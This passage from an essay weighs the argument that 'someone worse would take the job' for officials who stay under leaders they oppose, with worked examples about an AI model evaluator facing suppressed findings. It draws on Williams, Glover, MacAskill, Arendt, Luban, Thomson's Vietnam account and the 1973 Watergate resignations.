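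Finally, the evaluator should write down in advance what would make them leave, because leaders often restrict an official's work gradually, and each new limit may seem too small to resign over. The evaluator in the worked example might decide to leave if their output stays below 2.8 units a month for three months with no change expected, or if a manager removes a dangerous result from a report. They might accept lower output for a while if an important decision is due soon. They should also set a date to repeat the whole estimate, such as the end of April 2027, and give the conditions to a friend who will ask about them.

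## The argument that someone worse would take the job

Officials who stay under leaders they oppose often give the same reason: "If I go, someone worse will take my place." Spelled out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If the official resigns, someone else will fill the post.
2. That person would do more harm than the official, or less good.
3. An official should do whatever leads to the better outcome.
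4. So the official should stay.

The argument depends on empirical claims about who will fill the post and how they will behave, and the official may be wrong about them. It also assumes that only the outcome counts, which is a moral claim that hiring records can't settle.

Hostile leaders often leave a post empty. This strengthens the case for staying if an evaluator is still finding dangerous flaws in AI models, because an empty post is even worse than a weak successor. But if the evaluator's main task is now to remove alarming results from reports, an empty post may be the best outcome available. The case for staying therefore depends on the first premise only if the official is doing harm.

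"Worse" can also mean only slightly worse. If an official suppresses nine findings a year and a successor would suppress ten, staying prevents the suppression of one finding a year, which is a weak justification for suppressing nine. The argument also leaves out what the official could achieve in another job.

### George and the weapons laboratory

Bernard Williams devised the best-known test of the moral premise in *Against Utilitarianism*. George, a newly qualified chemist, can't find work, so his wife has to support the family, and their small children are suffering from the strain. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical weapons, which George opposes. The older man argues that the laboratory will carry on without George, and that if he refuses, the job will go to a rival who has no such scruples and would probably pursue the research with greater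 zeal.

Williams assumes that both empirical premises are true, so only the moral one is open to dispute. Utilitarians, who judge an act by its overall consequences, would tell George to take the job because his family would be better off and the weapons would arrive later.

Williams thought this left out something important, but he did not think people should always refuse to take part in harm. In a companion case, a traveller called Jim can save 19 of 20 prisoners by shooting the other one himself, and Williams thought Jim probably should. He objected that utilitarians find both cases too easy.

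*Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2019), a set of university lecture notes, separates two of Williams's objections to utilitarianism. One is that it makes people responsible for too much. If George refuses the job and his rival develops a deadlier gas, a utilitarian counts the result against George, though the rival chose to do it. The other concerns integrity, by which Williams meant living by the commitments that make a life one's own. George's opposition to these weapons is such a commitment, and a utilitarian expects him to drop it whenever someone else's plans mean that doing so would have better consequences.

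The first objection is open to doubt. A handout from MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* asks whether someone's duty to send money for famine relief depends on whether drought or government corruption caused the famine. Most people would probably say no. If they are right, people are not excused from preventing a harm just because someone else's decision caused it.

The integrity objection is harder to dismiss, but it does not always favour leaving. An evaluator who believes in testing AI models and is still allowed to test them acts on that belief by staying. Their position becomes like George's only if the job changes, for instance if a manager orders them to write reassuring reports about models they think are dangerous. If they then stayed because a successor would write those reports more enthusiastically, they would be accepting the argument the older chemist made to George.

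### Glover and MacAskill on making no difference

Most people are reluctant to take the excuse "if I don't do it, someone else will" very seriously. But Glover (1975), in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, pointed out that anyone who judges acts by their consequences will find it very hard to refute.

Glover first dealt with a related excuse, that one person's share of a harm is too small to matter. Suppose 100 bandits raid a village where 100 people each have a bowl of 100 beans. If every bandit takes one bean from each bowl, no villager could notice what any single bandit took, yet all the villagers go hungry. Each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm to each villager, which adds up to one whole lunch across the village. By the same reasoning, an evaluator who softens one sentence in every report can't dismiss each change as trivial.

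This does not defeat the excuse about being replaced, because the villagers would lose their lunch anyway if another bandit was waiting to take the same beans. Glover replied that a refusal has side effects. Glover wrote that acts of moral independence "help to create a climate where social pressures are less", so a refusal that fails to stop one harm may make the next refusal easier. On this view, a refusal is worth much less if no colleague hears about it. But Glover was not persuaded that people should keep out of an evil however much others suffer as a result, since that can put a clean conscience ahead of other people's welfare.

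In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013), the philosopher William MacAskill defends some morally controversial jobs on the grounds that someone else would otherwise do them. In one example, Sophie considers working as an engineer at a petrochemical company so that she can give much of her salary to charity. If she refuses, someone else will take the job and cause at least as much pollution. So her taking it makes nobody worse off, and it helps the people who benefit from her donations. MacAskill argues that even people harmed by climate change would want her to take the job if they were well informed.

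Often, though, a replacement would harm different people. A financial trader who speculates on wheat may hurt some poor families whom another trader would not have hurt. MacAskill accepts such a job only if the harm is an unintended side effect. If the trader does at least as much harm as a replacement would, the benefit must also be much larger than the harm. He does not defend what he calls reprehensible careers, such as working as a hit man or a concentration camp guard.

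MacAskill replies to Williams that a commitment can rest on a mistake. If Sophie opposes petrochemical companies because she cares about the climate, and working for one would help her protect it, integrity requires her to change her mind about the job. He gives the example of Friedrich Engels, who worked for a capitalist firm he hated in order to fund Karl Marx.

Sophie's employer has no control over her donations, so they still do good even if the company behaves badly. An evaluator, by contrast, does good through the same job in which leaders may order harm, and those leaders can stop the good work whenever they like. MacAskill's other example, Oskar Schindler, is closer to the official's position. Schindler made supplies for the German army and used the profits to save about 1,200 Jews, while deliberately running his factories less efficiently than a replacement would have. An official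 who claims to be doing something similar should have evidence comparable to Schindler's low output and the people he saved.

MacAskill also asks only which career an altruist has most reason to choose, a narrower question than what is permissible. 80,000 Hours, which he co-founded, later pointed out that most moral theories other than consequentialism forbid harming someone even if the harm would happen anyway. For example, it is still wrong to shoot someone whom a hitman is about to shoot.

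### Staying under a dictatorship

Some of the most careful writing about officials who stay is about Nazi Germany. These cases help show the structure of the choice between staying and resigning, and citing them is not meant to compare that regime with any present government.

In *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship*, a 1964 essay, the political theorist Hannah Arendt (2023) examines what officials said after the war. Many claimed they had stayed to prevent worse things, and that those who withdrew had thought only of their own souls. Others said somebody else would have done the same work. Arendt agreed that this is true of a bureaucracy, which treats every employee as a replaceable part. But a court tries a person, and it can ask why that person became or remained a replaceable part.

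Her main objection to choosing the lesser evil is that people "forget very quickly that they chose evil". The Nazi government introduced its measures against Jews gradually. Officials accepted each one because refusing would supposedly make things worse, and they never compared it with the situation before the measures began. An evaluator could fall into the same pattern on a far smaller scale by agreeing to delay a report, then to shorten it, then to leave out the score.

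Arendt also argued that an adult who obeys a government is supporting it, since no leader can do anything without help. If enough people withdrew, even without rebelling, the leader would be powerless. This counters the replacement argument, because a successor is available only if someone else is willing to serve. But the objection works only if many people withdraw together, and one official can rarely count on that. Arendt wrote that most of her essay applied to totalitarian governments, which implicate everyone who takes part in public life, not to dictatorships in general.

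*Complicity and Lesser Evils* (Luban, 2022) tests its argument on two lawyers who stayed in their posts in the Third Reich. Bernhard Lösener, a Nazi by conviction, was the Interior Ministry's legal specialist on Jewish matters. He helped draft the Nuremberg Laws, which took away Jews' citizenship, and fought to reduce the number of people the laws covered. Helmuth James von Moltke, who opposed the Nazis from the start, advised military intelligence on international law and tried to prevent war crimes. The regime executed him in January 1945.

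Lösener argued that a party zealot in his post would have done far more damage. Luban doubts this because Lösener's superior was partly on his side and might have chosen someone similar. Lösener also believed he had persuaded Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, to spare 20,000 Jews in mixed marriages, but Himmler may have had other reasons. Lösener intervened like this only now and then during his ten years in the job, and he does not explain in his memoir what he did the rest of the time, which a fair account would have to include.

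Even so, Luban thinks Lösener may have saved thousands of people, and concludes that Arendt's rule is too simple. The regime might have collapsed if everyone had quit, but very few people would have. Staying can be right if an official keeps resisting and has enough room to do so, which usually requires allies or at least silent sympathisers. Moltke was once outvoted by about two dozen officials, took the matter to their superiors and won. Luban thinks an official with nobody to appeal to should leave, because they would be taking part in wrongs they could not reduce.

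Luban does not treat the two men as typical. They achieved something by staying and left memoirs or letters, whereas officials who stayed and achieved nothing had less reason to write about it. His article is good evidence that staying can work under terrible conditions, but it doesn't show how often it does.

In *Response*, Erica Newland (2021) recognised the dilemma from her time as a career lawyer in the US Justice Department, which included the first two years of the Trump administration. According to an account that Luban quotes, she was uneasy about staying because she feared becoming the kind of official who wins a few exemptions from a bad law and then feels that they justify having worked there.

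### The effectiveness trap

*How Could Vietnam Happen?* (Thomson, 1968) describes how officials can keep their influence without using it. James Thomson worked on East Asia at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966, as the United States moved deeper into the Vietnam War. Officials there prized their "effectiveness", a mixture of training, style and connections that made senior people listen to them. Objecting too often could damage it, so they kept quiet on one issue to be effective on a later one, and reasoned the same way when the later one came.

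Saving influence for a more important issue is sometimes sensible. Suppose an evaluator can make only one serious objection before managers stop listening, and has a 50% chance of winning whenever they make it. Waiting for an issue three times as important is better if the evaluator is more than one-third likely to speak up when it arises. An evaluator who has already let several such issues pass should doubt that they are that likely to speak up.

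Leaders can also make dissent harmless by welcoming it. George Ball, a senior State Department official, became the government's devil's advocate on Vietnam. Colleagues periodically invited him to make his case, but the war still escalated. Thomson supposed that Ball felt he had fought for what was right, while the others felt they had given him a fair hearing. President Johnson is said to have greeted another doubter, Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Thomson admits that things might have got worse faster if Ball had kept silent or left earlier.

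The government also used doubters to reassure critics. One of Thomson's colleagues, who had worked on the region since 1954, spent three-quarters of his time on public relations, including meetings with outraged clergymen and academics. Thomson had to prepare a pamphlet called *Why Vietnam* and failed to get a question mark added to the title. Loyal "can-do guys" replaced the increasingly pessimistic experts, so the fear of a worse successor was reasonable. But an expert who stayed to keep such a person out could help the policy by making it look more thoughtful than it was.

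Thomson wrote about his own colleagues from memory after leaving the government, so he may have been too hard on those who stayed. His account still suggests that we can tell influence from mere access by counting the decisions that changed after an official objected, rather than the meetings the official was invited to.

### October 1973

Attorney General Elliot Richardson's resignation over Watergate is a good test of the argument because two other officials received the same order within hours. On 20 October 1973, President Nixon told Richardson to dismiss Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor, who had demanded Nixon's recordings. Richardson refused and resigned because he had promised the Senate to protect Cox's independence. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused and left; he said he had resigned, while the White House said it had fired him. The order then passed to Robert Bork,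 the solicitor general, who became acting attorney general and dismissed Cox that evening.

The two departures did not stop the order, which someone else carried out the same day, as the replacement argument predicts. But they made it more politically damaging for Nixon. He might otherwise have presented the dismissal as an administrative dispute, but the country's two most senior law officers had refused to carry it out. Ruckelshaus's departure also made it harder to blame Richardson's personal scruples. Members of Congress began moves towards impeachment, and Nixon gave way over the recordings within days.

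Bork thought the president had the legal authority to give the order, and he had made no promise to the Senate. He planned to carry it out and then resign, so that nobody would think he had done it to keep his job. Richardson and Ruckelshaus urged him to stay, since the department needed someone to run it. Bork was last in its established line of succession, and if he left too, Nixon might have installed an outsider while other senior lawyers resigned.

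Bork's decision to stay did not prevent Cox's dismissal, and he also signed the order that abolished the special prosecutor's office as a separate body. But Cox's staff kept their jobs and continued the investigation inside the department. On 1 November, after the public outcry, Bork appointed a new special prosecutor, Leon Jaworski, with stronger protection against dismissal. Jaworski took the dispute over further recordings to the Supreme Court and won, and Nixon resigned in August 1974.

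Richardson thought it right for himself to leave and for Bork to stay. These judgements are consistent, because Richardson, unlike Bork, would have broken a promise by obeying, and because Bork's departure could have left the department without a leader. Each official's choice also depended on what the others had done. Bork might have done more good by refusing if Nixon had had nobody else to turn to, but neither he nor Richardson could be sure of that.

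It is unclear how much Bork's decision to stay contributed, because Congress and the public might have forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor whoever was running the department. The case also makes resignation look more effective than it usually is, since it involved three famous officials, an obvious abuse of power and a Congress controlled by the other party.

### Checks before relying on the argument

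An official tempted by the replacement argument should first ask whether leaders want them to do harm or are only preventing them from doing good, because the argument is much weaker if they are being asked to do harm. An evaluator who runs tests but may not publish the results is doing less good than they could, while one who signs a report after a manager has removed a dangerous result is helping to mislead its readers. As Luban says of Lösener, an official may have both reduced a harm and caused some of it, and the two don't cancel out.

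The line between withholding a result and changing it is blurred, because withholding may mislead people just as much if the public assumes that a silent office has found nothing wrong. But the replacement argument assumes that an official must either obey or leave, when an official can often refuse one task without resigning. The evaluator can decline to sign, put the reason in writing, and leave the manager to decide whether to sign personally, find someone else or start a dismissal.

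The official's presence may also make a hollow office look credible, because outsiders can't see private resistance. Luban describes Friedrich Reck, a German diarist who hated the Nazis and followed the news closely, yet accused Moltke of providing cover for their crimes. If Reck could misjudge Moltke so badly, less attentive people could easily take a respected expert's presence as approval.

But few people outside the field could name an AI evaluator, and the office's official status probably reassures the public more than any employee does. The concern applies mainly to well-known experts and to officials whom leaders send to meet critics, as they did in Thomson's time. These officials can refuse to speak for the office or to put their names on its reports. If leaders keep citing an official's presence as proof that the work is being done well, and the official can't correct them, staying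 does harm even if the official's own work is honest.

Self-interest can also make officials exaggerate how bad a successor would be. Officials who stay keep their salary, security clearance and place among colleagues, and the argument that someone worse would replace them makes staying look like a sacrifice. People also tend to remember more resistance than there was. The West German chancellor Konrad Adenauer joked that more people seemed to have joined the July 1944 plot against Hitler than had lived in Germany at the time.

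But self-interest can favour leaving too, since a better-paid offer can make the work seem less important than it is. Possible bias is therefore a reason to ask someone with less at stake rather than to resign. Bork later wrote that after the dismissal Nixon had promised him the next Supreme Court vacancy, so his own view that he should stay would have been weak evidence. Richardson and Ruckelshaus's advice was much better evidence, because they had just given up their own jobs and gained nothing if he kept his.
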